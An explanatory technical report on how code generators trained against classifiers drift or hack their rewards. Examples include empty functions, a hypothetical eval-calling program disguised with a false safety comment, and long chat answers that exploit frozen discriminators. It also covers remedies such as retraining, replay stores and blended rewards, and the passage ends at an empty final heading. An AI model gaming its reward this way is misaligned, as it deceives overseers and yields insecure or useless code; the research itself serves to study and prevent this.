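A generator can improve its score by writing each line more carefully or by writing fewer lines. Writing fewer lines is usually much easier to learn. The starting model already writes short functions some of the time, and training only has to make them more frequent, whereas writing long functions without errors may require an ability the model lacks. The extreme case is the empty function, like program D in the running example. Some classifiers could instead give higher scores to longer programs, such as a vulnerability detector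 that looks for input checks or a discriminator whose reference programs are long.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that four methods for making generated code more secure often removed the vulnerable lines altogether or produced code unrelated to the task. Two of the methods fine-tune the generator on secure and insecure code, one changes how the generator chooses tokens, and one revises the prompt after a scanner finds a problem. One prompt asked for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The original model's program passed all the tests but had a vulnerability in how it handled file paths. With the method that changes token choice, the same model wrote only the imports and the function's first line, which no scanner would flag. None of the four methods is reinforcement learning on a classifier's score, so the study is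 only indirect evidence about how often that kind of training leads to the same behavior.

Dai and colleagues also explain that earlier evaluations missed the problem because researchers usually measured security on one set of prompts and functionality on another. A generator that writes empty functions for the security prompts and working code for the others does well on both. To detect drift, an evaluator has to run the tests and the security scan on the same programs. Dai and colleagues score each program as zero if it has a vulnerability and otherwise as (e^t − 1)/(e − 1), where t is the fraction of tests it passes. A secure program gets 0.38 if it passes half its tests and zero if it passes none, as when it is empty. Many of the methods made the original model worse on combined measures of this kind.

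### An early experiment with compilation as the reward

Korbak and colleagues used a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 for their experiment on compilable Python functions. They first trained it on GitHub functions shorter than 128 tokens. The reward came from the check that Python's interactive interpreter uses to decide whether a string is valid code. This check catches syntax errors but doesn't run the function. The model wrote functions without a prompt, so it had no specification to drift from. The experiment is still useful because they measured what else about the code changed as more of it compiled.

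When compilation was the only reward, most functions shrank to one-liners, such as a method whose whole body is `return self._series`. A one-line function that compiles gets the same reward as an elaborate one, which has more places for a syntax error. No KL penalty kept the generator writing longer functions. Two standard measures of diversity improved, but apparently because the functions were so short. The functions' average length and number of syntax-tree nodes showed how much simpler the code had become.

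When this reward was multiplied by each generated function's probability under the starting model, the compilation rate did not improve for a while, then quickly reached 100% as the generator began producing only a two-line function called `set_OwnerId`. This happened even though the multiplication might seem to encourage ordinary-looking code.

The method that avoided both outcomes had the starting model restricted to functions that compile as its target. Let b(y) be 1 if function y compiles and 0 otherwise, and let P(y) = p0(y)·b(y). Dividing P by its total, Z, gives the target distribution p. Training reduces the KL divergence of p from the generator pθ. The gradient of that divergence is

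∇KL(p, pθ) = −(1/Z) · E[ (P(y)/q(y)) · ∇ log pθ(y) ]

The average is over functions sampled from q, an earlier copy of the generator. The trainer replaces q with the current generator whenever the current generator is closer to the target. Training treats each sampled function like a reference program in supervised cross-entropy, but weights it by P(y)/q(y).

Dividing by q(y) prevents the collapse. Suppose the starting model writes two functions that compile, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. If P is the reward, the first function's reward is always three times the second's, so the generator maximizes its average reward by writing only the first. With the weight P/q, the first function's weight falls as it becomes more common. The two weights are equal when the first is three times as common as the second, which is also their ratio in the target. The KL divergence is also very large if the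 generator almost never writes something that is common in the target, so training strongly pushes the generator to keep writing the longer functions.

The generator's code compiled more often and was little shorter than before. The generator also predicted unseen human code slightly better, and its own code broke Python's style rules slightly less often. Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning which functions compile helped the model fit real code. But their method works only without prompts, because the normalizing constant Z would be different for each prompt.

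### Combining a compiler with a discriminator

*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) uses prompts in an approach it calls RLCF (reinforcement learning with coordinated feedback). The training data are 75,000 Java programs that solve about 250 problems. For each example, the trainer picks a method in a program and uses everything before the method's body as the prompt and the body as the reference. The generator first learns from the references by supervised cross-entropy and then starts reinforcement learning.

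If the generated code does not compile, the trainer cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there. If it compiles, the discriminator reads the prompt with the generated code and the prompt with the reference, and assigns a number f to each. The reward is

tanh( f(x, generated code) − f(x, reference) )

The score is positive if the discriminator rates the generated code as more likely to be the reference. Each token also incurs a KL penalty.

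The paper illustrates the need for both signals with a single prompt for a program that prints "bust" if three integers add up to at least 22 and "win" otherwise. Trained with both the compiler and the discriminator, the generator wrote a sensible answer. It wrote code that closely resembled the reference but had trivial errors when trained with only the discriminator, and code that passed every check but made no sense when trained with only the compiler. This one example doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

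The closest thing to a measurement of this drift is a comparison with an adapted version of CodeRL that rewards only compilation. The table shows results on a set of basic Java problems for the generators CodeGen (350 million parameters) and CodeT5 (770 million). Pass@1 is the percentage of problems that a single attempt solves, and pass@100 is the percentage that at least one of 100 attempts solves. The last column for each model is the percentage of single attempts that compile.

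| Training | CodeGen pass@1 | CodeGen pass@100 | CodeGen compiles | CodeT5 pass@1 | CodeT5 pass@100 | CodeT5 compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54 | 11.34 | 60.68 | 4.17 | 9.27 | 56.44 |
| Supervised cross-entropy on the Java programs | 5.20 | 11.34 | 66.18 | 4.68 | 11.85 | 59.90 |
| Compilation as the only reward | 3.62 | 9.28 | 72.39 | 4.15 | 12.88 | 61.65 |
| RLCF, fixed discriminator | 5.04 | 13.91 | 70.02 | 6.60 | 16.49 | 63.62 |
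| RLCF, retrained discriminator | 5.08 | 13.40 | 71.82 | 6.32 | 16.49 | 62.68 |

With compilation as the only reward, CodeGen's programs compiled much more often but solved fewer problems, which is consistent with specification drift. CodeT5's programs also compiled more often, but its pass@1 hardly changed and its pass@100 went up. So a narrow reward did not always harm the generator in these conditions. However, all the models also had supervised fine-tuning on other problems from the benchmark before the test, which may have repaired some of the drift.

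CodeT5 and CodeGen both solved more problems when trained with RLCF than with the compilation reward. For CodeT5, RLCF was also clearly better than supervised training on the same Java programs. For CodeGen, supervised training was slightly better on pass@1 (5.20% against 5.08%), and RLCF was better only when the model had many attempts. A third generator, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, improved from 1.88% to 2.03% on pass@1 and from 7.21% to 10.82% on pass@100.

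On MathQA, a set of arithmetic word problems, almost every program compiles, so avoiding compile errors explains little of any improvement. RLCF raised pass@1 from 18.21% to 18.82% for CodeGen, from 10.28% to 12.69% for CodeT5 and from 3.26% to 7.71% for GPT-2. These gains suggest that the discriminator helped the generators follow their prompts, although CodeGen's gain is small.

Retraining the discriminator during reinforcement learning made little difference. In theory it should help, because a drifting generator produces new kinds of off-topic code, which can serve as negative examples for retraining. On the Java problems, the fixed discriminator was slightly better for CodeT5, and the two were almost equal for CodeGen. The pass@100 percentages are multiples of 1/194, so the test set evidently had 194 problems, and the gap between 13.91% and 13.40% is one problem. On MathQA, the retrained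 discriminator scored about one percentage point higher on pass@1 for both generators. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* suggests that the KL penalty kept the generators so close to their starting points that the original discriminator remained suitable. If so, retraining could matter more with a weaker penalty.

Training the discriminator before reinforcement learning mattered more. CodeT5 reached a pass@1 of 6.32% when its discriminator was first trained on the starting generator's programs, but 5.18% when the discriminator was trained from scratch alongside the generator. An untrained discriminator is easy to fool, so early in training the generator can earn rewards for programs that don't follow the prompt.

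### Discriminators that learn style instead of quality

Harer and colleagues warned that adversarial training does not by itself tie the output to the input. It does not necessarily reward quality either, because a discriminator can use any difference between the reference programs and the generated ones. Suppose all the references are correct and have a comment at the top, while the generated programs never have the comment and are correct 70% of the time. A discriminator that checks for the comment is always right. One that checks only for errors recognises all the references but misclassifies 70% of the generated programs as references, so with equal numbers of each it is right 65% of the time. Training therefore favours a discriminator that checks for the comment, and the generator can then get a high reward by adding the comment to wrong programs.

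*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument about discriminators for mathematical and medical reasoning. If every expert solution is a positive example and every model solution is a negative one, the discriminator learns to recognise the expert's style. The paper instead labels a model solution as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. It also uses expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a reversed arithmetic sign, as negative examples. Both styles then appear among the positive and the negative examples.

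The paper tested these changes by training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With the simple labels, the trained model solved 31% of the problems, and the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18. Labelling by answer agreement raised these to 56% and 0.47. Adding the corrupted expert solutions raised the correlation to 0.54 but left accuracy at 56%. The corrupted examples did, however, make the reward better at choosing among finished solutions, as picking the best of several added 18 percentage points to accuracy, compared with 8 for answer agreement alone.

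Adapting this to code is harder because a program has no short final answer to compare. The nearest equivalent is to run the generated program and the reference on the same inputs and compare their outputs, but a classifier is often used to avoid running code. Corrupted references are easier to produce, for example by changing a comparison operator in a working program. Pairing a reference program with the wrong prompt is even easier. The program keeps the style of the references but doesn't do what the prompt asks, so a discriminator has to use the prompt to reject it.

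## How generators exploit a classifier's errors, and whether retraining it helps

Unlike specification drift, reward hacking depends on the classifier making mistakes. Suppose the generator in the running example can also write a fifth program, E, which returns the median but first passes its input to `eval`, a Python function that runs any code it receives, so an attacker could use E to run commands on the machine. The detector still gives E a score of 0.995, because E contains a comment that the input is safe, and such comments were common in the secure programs in the detector's training data. The starting model writes E about once in 10,000 attempts. If the score is the only reward and there is no KL penalty, the generator with the highest average score now writes E every time.

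Rare errors like this barely affect a classifier's measured accuracy. If the classifier badly overrates one in 10,000 of the starting model's programs, a test set of 1,000 programs has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Reinforcement learning uses many more samples, and at 2,000 programs per step, an overrated one will appear about every five steps. It will often have the highest score in its group, so the update makes the generator more likely to produce it and similar programs.

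*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between two distributions. A reward model can be accurate on the kinds of answers in its training data, but optimisation changes the generator's answers, and the reward model may not be accurate on the new ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example from chat in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The generator kept producing apologies because they scored highly, and training collapsed.

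### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways a high score can mislead. The two most relevant here are named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z. Outputs with high scores then tend to have lucky noise as well as high quality. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with a given score is

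average quality + (score − average score) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality, an output that scores two points above average is only one point better on average. Selecting by score then helps less than it appears to, but it doesn't make outputs worse on average.

In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and quality weakens or disappears outside the classifier's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a generator that optimises this score will write answers too long to be useful. They think extremal Goodhart is the main reason true quality eventually falls.

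### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its judgements. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the score of one of these smaller models.

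The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting point, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. So a generator that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance has lost its whole improvement, and beyond that point it is worse than the starting model.

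Larger reward models had a smaller b, which raises the peak and moves it further away. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making a single pass. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one.

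Gao and colleagues trained with no KL penalty in most of their experiments. Adding one had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the generator closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. This suggests that correcting one known error leaves others for the generator to exploit.

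### More recent measurements

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

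σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the probability that a given answer suits a given prompt. The proof relies on M comparisons involving at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the generator can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is about 13.3 even if every answer suits every prompt, so increasing K beyond 13.3 cannot raise the limit.

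Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true quality reached at each value. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but with either curve the benefit of more data grows very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40%.

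These experiments selected or reweighted samples from the starting model instead of training a generator. The theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about the quality of the answers, so it does not limit what a developer can gain by collecting new comparisons on outputs that currently exploit the classifier's errors.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning or is already present in the starting model. It compared models before and after training, using a more reliable check to judge correctness. When the reward was exploitable, reinforcement learning created failures that the starting model did not have. In some settings, answers whose reward had increased were more likely to be failures than answers in general. Some models also ended up producing the same template, which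 earned a high reward whatever the input was.

*Cooper* (2025) reports a run on mathematics problems in which a generator trained with a fixed reward model reached 58% accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, then fell below 52% around step 120. Its average training reward rose to nearly 1.0 at the same time, so the reward alone would not have revealed the decline. When the reward model was also trained throughout, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, close to the peak with the fixed reward model. In this experiment, updating the reward model mainly prevented the decline.

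### Retraining in rounds

The simplest form of retraining is to stop occasionally, collect labels for the generator's latest outputs, train the classifier on them and continue. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the generator covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)·(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

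R = d · (a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the true gain. Three rounds add about 1.1·b·d, and nine add twice that. The constant a does not change, so retraining doesn't recover the part of the gain lost to random noise in the score. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and note that it must fail when the rounds become very short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran this kind of experiment, again with a large reward model as the ground truth. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained. The most robust procedure was to start each round from the original generator instead of the latest one. This discards any overoptimised behaviour learned in earlier rounds, but it also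 limits how far the generator can improve.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A discriminator is easier to retrain than most classifiers because the trainer always knows which outputs came from the generator, so nobody has to label them. Chi and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses this to update the discriminator at every step. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, here GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 chat prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score.

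The training has four steps:

1. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, the generator trains on GPT-5-Chat's answers with supervised cross-entropy. Meanwhile the discriminator learns to score those answers above the generator's.
2. After the warm-up, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. The discriminator scores the answers, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards to update the generator, with only a very weak KL penalty.
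4. The discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the prompt. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model and falls as the reference's score rises above the generated answer's.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data. The whole process takes about 2,400 updates.

To find out whether step 4 matters, Chi and colleagues also trained a generator against a frozen discriminator. They gave the generator its usual warm-up, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the generator was exploiting it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. With the retrained discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps, and they saw no sign of reward hacking.

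The difference arises because an ideal discriminator learns a log ratio with the generator's probability in the denominator. If very long answers become ten times as common in the generator's outputs, their ideal score falls by log 10, or about 2.3. The frozen discriminator's score for them does not change, so training keeps pushing the generator to produce more of them.

However, retraining the classifier did not keep answers at exactly GPT-5-Chat's length. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 afterwards. For each run, Chi and colleagues also chose the saved version that a judge model scored highest among those with answers of acceptable length, so their final results depended partly on a separate length check.

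The warm-up mattered too. The table shows the judge's average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the main test set, that model scored 48.7 before any of this training, and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Training | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the generator's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
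| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its warm-up, the generator writes answers that are easy to tell from GPT-5-Chat's. Chi and colleagues think this large gap made the discriminator's feedback less useful. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the generator has learned from the references but the discriminator has not, and the discriminator's early scores contain little information. Reinforcement learning then gave a slightly worse result than supervised training alone.

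A larger discriminator did not help. When Chi and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the score on the main test set fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were better, but theirs were fixed, whereas a discriminator that is still learning also has to stay well matched to its generator.

All of these experiments used chat models, and none measured whether code worked. A judge can notice an overly long chat answer more easily than a subtle bug in a program.

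### Keeping examples of old failures

Retraining the discriminator only on the latest outputs can leave it unable to detect earlier tricks. Suppose the generator starts adding false safety comments to its programs, then stops once the discriminator learns to detect them. The comments disappear from the discriminator's new training data, and after enough updates it may no longer detect them. The generator can then earn high rewards by adding them again.

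Ma and colleagues changed GAD to prevent this. They store the 4,096 most recent comparisons, about 16 training steps' worth, and draw half of each discriminator batch from the store and half from the current generator. GRPO still trains the generator on its newest answers, so the old outputs are used only to train the discriminator. The discriminator receives the same number of examples as in GAD, so any improvement comes from the choice of examples, not extra training.

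Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and had three judge models score the answers on four sets of chat prompts. Averaged over the four sets, the stored comparisons improved the scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD, depending on the model and the judge. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of model, judge and prompt set. These results are not independent, because the judges scored the same answers, but Ma and colleagues also repeated the training with three random seeds for each model.

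The discriminator's accuracy also became steadier. Ma and colleagues measured how often it could tell the generator's new answers from the references just before each of 748 updates. With GAD, accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41.4%. With stored comparisons, it fell below 50% once, to 46.1%. Below 50%, the discriminator gives the generator's answers the higher score more often than not. These figures come from a single run, and the two generators produced different answers, which may partly explain the steadier accuracy.

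The same experiments partly test GAD itself, which retrains the discriminator at every step. This was enough to beat supervised training on average, though the advantage ranged from just 0.1 points to 2.4, depending on the model and the judge.

Old comparisons make the discriminator's score slightly out of date for the current generator. Ma and colleagues prove that keeping them is still worthwhile if they reduce the random variation in the score by more than they add in systematic error. A store that covers only 16 steps limits the systematic error but discards older failures.

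The method in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead keeps all past answers. It trains one language model as both the generator and the discriminator, which the paper calls a critic. The critic is given a question with an expert's answer and a generated one, reasons about them in writing, and then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics problems, the generator gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the generated answer by mistake, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic gets 1 for being right and 0.55 for a tie. Half of the critic's training examples come from the stored past answers.

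Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, removing one part of the method at a time. The full method solved 41.3% of the test problems. Removing the store caused the largest drop, to 35.4%, which is about the same as supervised training on the experts' answers (35.7%). Without the store, the critic's reward also began to swing widely after about 300 steps, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the generator cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Eventually the critic's output was always a tie, so it provided no training signal for the generator.

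The tie option was meant to prevent random rewards, though. When the generator's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that must choose between them can only guess. Accuracy was 38.6% without the tie option, and 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, with no expert answer for comparison.

Keeping every old answer did not make training stable on all tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poetry, the rewards of both the generator and the critic fluctuated throughout, although the poems improved overall. They suggest that some of the fluctuation may reflect real disagreement about what makes a good poem.

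### Errors that retraining cannot correct

Retraining can correct an error only if the new training data reveal it. A discriminator's labels record only who wrote each program, but a vulnerability detector's labels must record whether each program is secure, so a person or a tool has to check the generator's latest code. If that tool also accepts `eval` when a comment says the input is safe, retraining on its verdicts will teach the detector to keep giving program E a high score.

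New kinds of output can also appear faster than the classifier learns to reject them. In a student report from a 2025 Stanford course, a discriminator for code gave a high score to a function header followed by meaningless Russian text, apparently because it had been trained only on code. The generator's training collapsed near step 1,950, even though the students were retraining the discriminator, using a KL penalty, and rewarding similarity to a reference program. They suggest adding text that is not code to the discriminator's training data, which would address this particular error. The result comes from one small model, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is.

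Even a well-trained discriminator is a less effective reward than a direct check of the answer. Cai and colleagues also trained models on the mathematics problems with an exact check as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 50.9% of problems when trained with the exact check and 41.3% when trained with the discriminator. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.2% and 57.5%. Their discriminator received the question and an expert's answer for every comparison, which is much more information about the task than most code classifiers receive.

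A discriminator that is given the prompt and a reference program can learn something about the specification, and retraining it may preserve what it learned as the generator changes. It is uncertain whether this helps for code, since fixed and retrained discriminators scored nearly the same in the RLCF experiments on Java. A vulnerability detector that is given only the code doesn't learn about the specification, so retraining it can't have this benefit.

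In the running example, retraining the detector on correct labels for E would teach it that E is insecure. Suppose E's score falls from 0.995 to 0.10. The generator then goes back to writing D, the empty function. D really is secure, so retraining on correct labels will never lower its score. To stop the generator from writing D, the reward must also measure whether the function returns a median.

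## Blended rewards that also measure the specification

A blended reward combines the classifier's score with other measurements, such as test results. In the running example, suppose retraining has already lowered the score of E, the program with the `eval` call, to 0.10, and the trainer now adds a bonus w to the reward of any program that passes a set of tests. B passes and earns 0.80 + w, while the empty program D fails and still earns 0.99, so B has the highest reward once w exceeds 0.19.

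The tests have to distinguish a median from other results. If the only test is the list 1, 2, 3, the mean equals the median, so C passes too. C then earns 0.90 + w and beats B however large w is. The bonus doesn't correct the classifier's errors either. E returns the median, so without the retraining it would earn 0.995 + w and win.

### Sums, products and gates

Let s be the classifier's score and t the share of tests that a program passes. A weighted sum gives a reward of s + w·t, and a product gives s·t. A gate gives s if t reaches a threshold and zero otherwise. The table applies these rules to the running example with four test lists: [1, 2, 3], [4, 4, 4], [2, 4, 6], and [1, 2, 9]. The mean equals the median for the first three lists, so C passes three of the four tests.

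| Program | s | t | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Product | Gate at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (median) | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B (median, checks input) | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C (mean) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0 |
| D (empty) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is a sum, a high score can make up for failing the task. With a weight of 0.2, B ranks above D, but C gets the highest reward because it keeps three-quarters of the bonus and has a higher score than B. B ranks first once w exceeds 0.4. Scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so if t is pass or fail, any w above 1 ranks every passing program above every failing one. If t gives partial credit for n tests, failing one test lowers the reward by only w/n, so w must be above n to guarantee the same ranking.

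*SecureCodeRL* adds the share of tests passed, weighted by 0.6, to the security score, weighted by 0.4. A program that passes half its tests and has a perfect security score therefore gets a higher reward (0.7) than one that passes every test but has a security score of zero (0.6).

With a product, a program that passes no tests earns nothing, whatever its score. Some trade-off remains, since a program that passes 80% of its tests with a score of 1 earns as much as one that passes them all with a score of 0.8. A gate at t = 1 removes the trade-off, because the score only ranks programs that pass every test. RLCF's compiler check is a gate of this kind, with a reward of −1 for code that fails. The measurements in a product must also never be negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one and a program that is bad in both respects could earn a high reward.

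*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes converting each score to an estimated probability that the output is good and adding the logarithms. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total is high only if the output is good in every respect. If one output has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two properties, and another has 0.5 for both, they tie when the trainer adds either the probabilities or the log-odds. Adding the logarithms gives −4.6 for the first and −1.4 for the second, so the balanced output scores higher.

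The effect of a bonus also depends on the KL penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards, where each reward multiplies a program's starting probability by its own factor. A pass-or-fail bonus w therefore multiplies the odds of meeting the specification by e^(w/β). In the running example with β = 0.1, the share of programs that meet the specification is 0.27 under the raw score alone. If C fails the tests, a bonus of 0.2 raises that share to 0.74 and a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. A bonus just above 0.19 makes B the best single output but still leaves about a quarter of the programs wrong.

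### Prompts that the generator cannot yet solve

Even a large bonus has no effect when every sampled program fails. Suppose GRPO samples C three times and D once, the tests are pass-or-fail, and w is 10. No program gets the bonus, so the rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99. After normalisation, D has an advantage of 1.73 and each copy of C has −0.58. The update therefore makes D, the empty function, more likely, and this can happen repeatedly on prompts that are too hard for the generator. With a product or a gate, all four rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

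It is safer for a generator to learn nothing from incorrect code, but this wastes attempts that were nearly right. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel received a reward of 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one received zero. When the generator had one attempt at each task, its average reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Many kernels needed only a small fix to compile but received no reward. When the researchers tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran, the generator learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

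Letting the generator revise each kernel over several turns during training, and giving early attempts credit for later improvements, produced faster kernels. With 16 series of eight attempts per task, generators trained with and without revisions both solved 82% of the test tasks. On average, the best kernels ran at 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation when training included revisions, and at 0.85 times when it did not.

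Summing rewards has another weakness when one goal is much easier than the other. *GDPO* reports that a generator often pursues the easier goal almost regardless of the weights. In its mathematics experiments, which rewarded accuracy and short answers, giving the easier reward only when the harder goal was met worked better than increasing the harder goal's weight. For a code generator, security can be the easier goal, since an empty function is secure.

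*GDPO* also points out that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, the better output gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one more requirement than the other or two more. Normalising each reward separately before adding them preserves this difference. But normalising a classifier's score separately could do harm, because trivial differences in the score can then have about as much influence as the difference between passing and failing the tests.

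### SecCoderX's vulnerability detector

SecCoderX, which Wu and colleagues built to make generated code more secure, has no tests for its 24,000 training prompts. The prompts come from datasets of vulnerable code. For each sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested projects where such code might appear and wrote programming tasks likely to lead to the same weakness. Writing good tests for so many tasks would cost too much, so the reward combines a vulnerability detector's output with measurements of the program's length and structure.

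The detector is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 37,000 labelled samples with explanations written by GPT-4.1. They then trained it with GRPO on further labelled samples, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The detector receives a program and one type of weakness to look for, such as writing outside the bounds of an array. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a yes-or-no verdict. It does not receive the prompt, so it can't check whether the program meets the specification.

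Wu and colleagues measured the detector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable programs that are flagged). The detector's F1 averaged 67.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same model before this training and 66.3% for GPT-4.1. Without the hint about the type of weakness, the detector scored 64.0%.

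These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every program has an F1 of 66.7% when half the programs in the test set are vulnerable. On such a set, a detector with SecCoderX's average precision of 59.4% and recall of 81.2% would label about 44% of the secure programs and 19% of the vulnerable ones as secure. Its labels are informative, but many of the rewards are wrong.

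### SecCoderX's reward

The reward compares each new program with a reference, which is the program that the generator itself wrote for the same prompt before reinforcement learning. It uses four measurements:

- Format is 1 if the program is inside a marked code block and 0 otherwise.
- Vulnerability is 2 if the detector finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the reference's. It is −0.5 if the program is 30% to 50% shorter than the reference, and −2 in all other cases.
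- Similarity is the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that also appear in the new program, from 0 to 1. A syntax tree represents how a program's statements and expressions fit inside one another. The comparison ignores the names of variables and functions.

The length limits allow more growth than shrinkage because most security fixes add code, such as an input check. The total reward is

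format + vulnerability + length + vulnerability · length · (1 + similarity)

The last part, the interaction term, is zero for insecure code, so similarity counts only when the detector finds the program secure. The table shows the reward for some possible programs.

| Program | Format | Vulnerability | Length | Similarity | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, normal length, similar structure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
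| Secure, normal length, different structure | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Insecure, normal length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Insecure, twice as long | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Secure, twice as long | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −7.2 | −6.2 |

If the vulnerability term were the only reward, the empty program and good secure code would each earn 2 points. Under the full formula, good secure code earns 10.6 points more than the empty program, and even insecure code of normal length earns 5 points more.

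Under this formula, a secure program twice as long as the reference receives a lower reward than an insecure program of the same length or an empty program. This happens because the interaction term multiplies the negative length value by the vulnerability value, and higher similarity makes the result even more negative. If a short function needs a thorough fix, training could push the generator away from writing one.

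### What SecCoderX achieved

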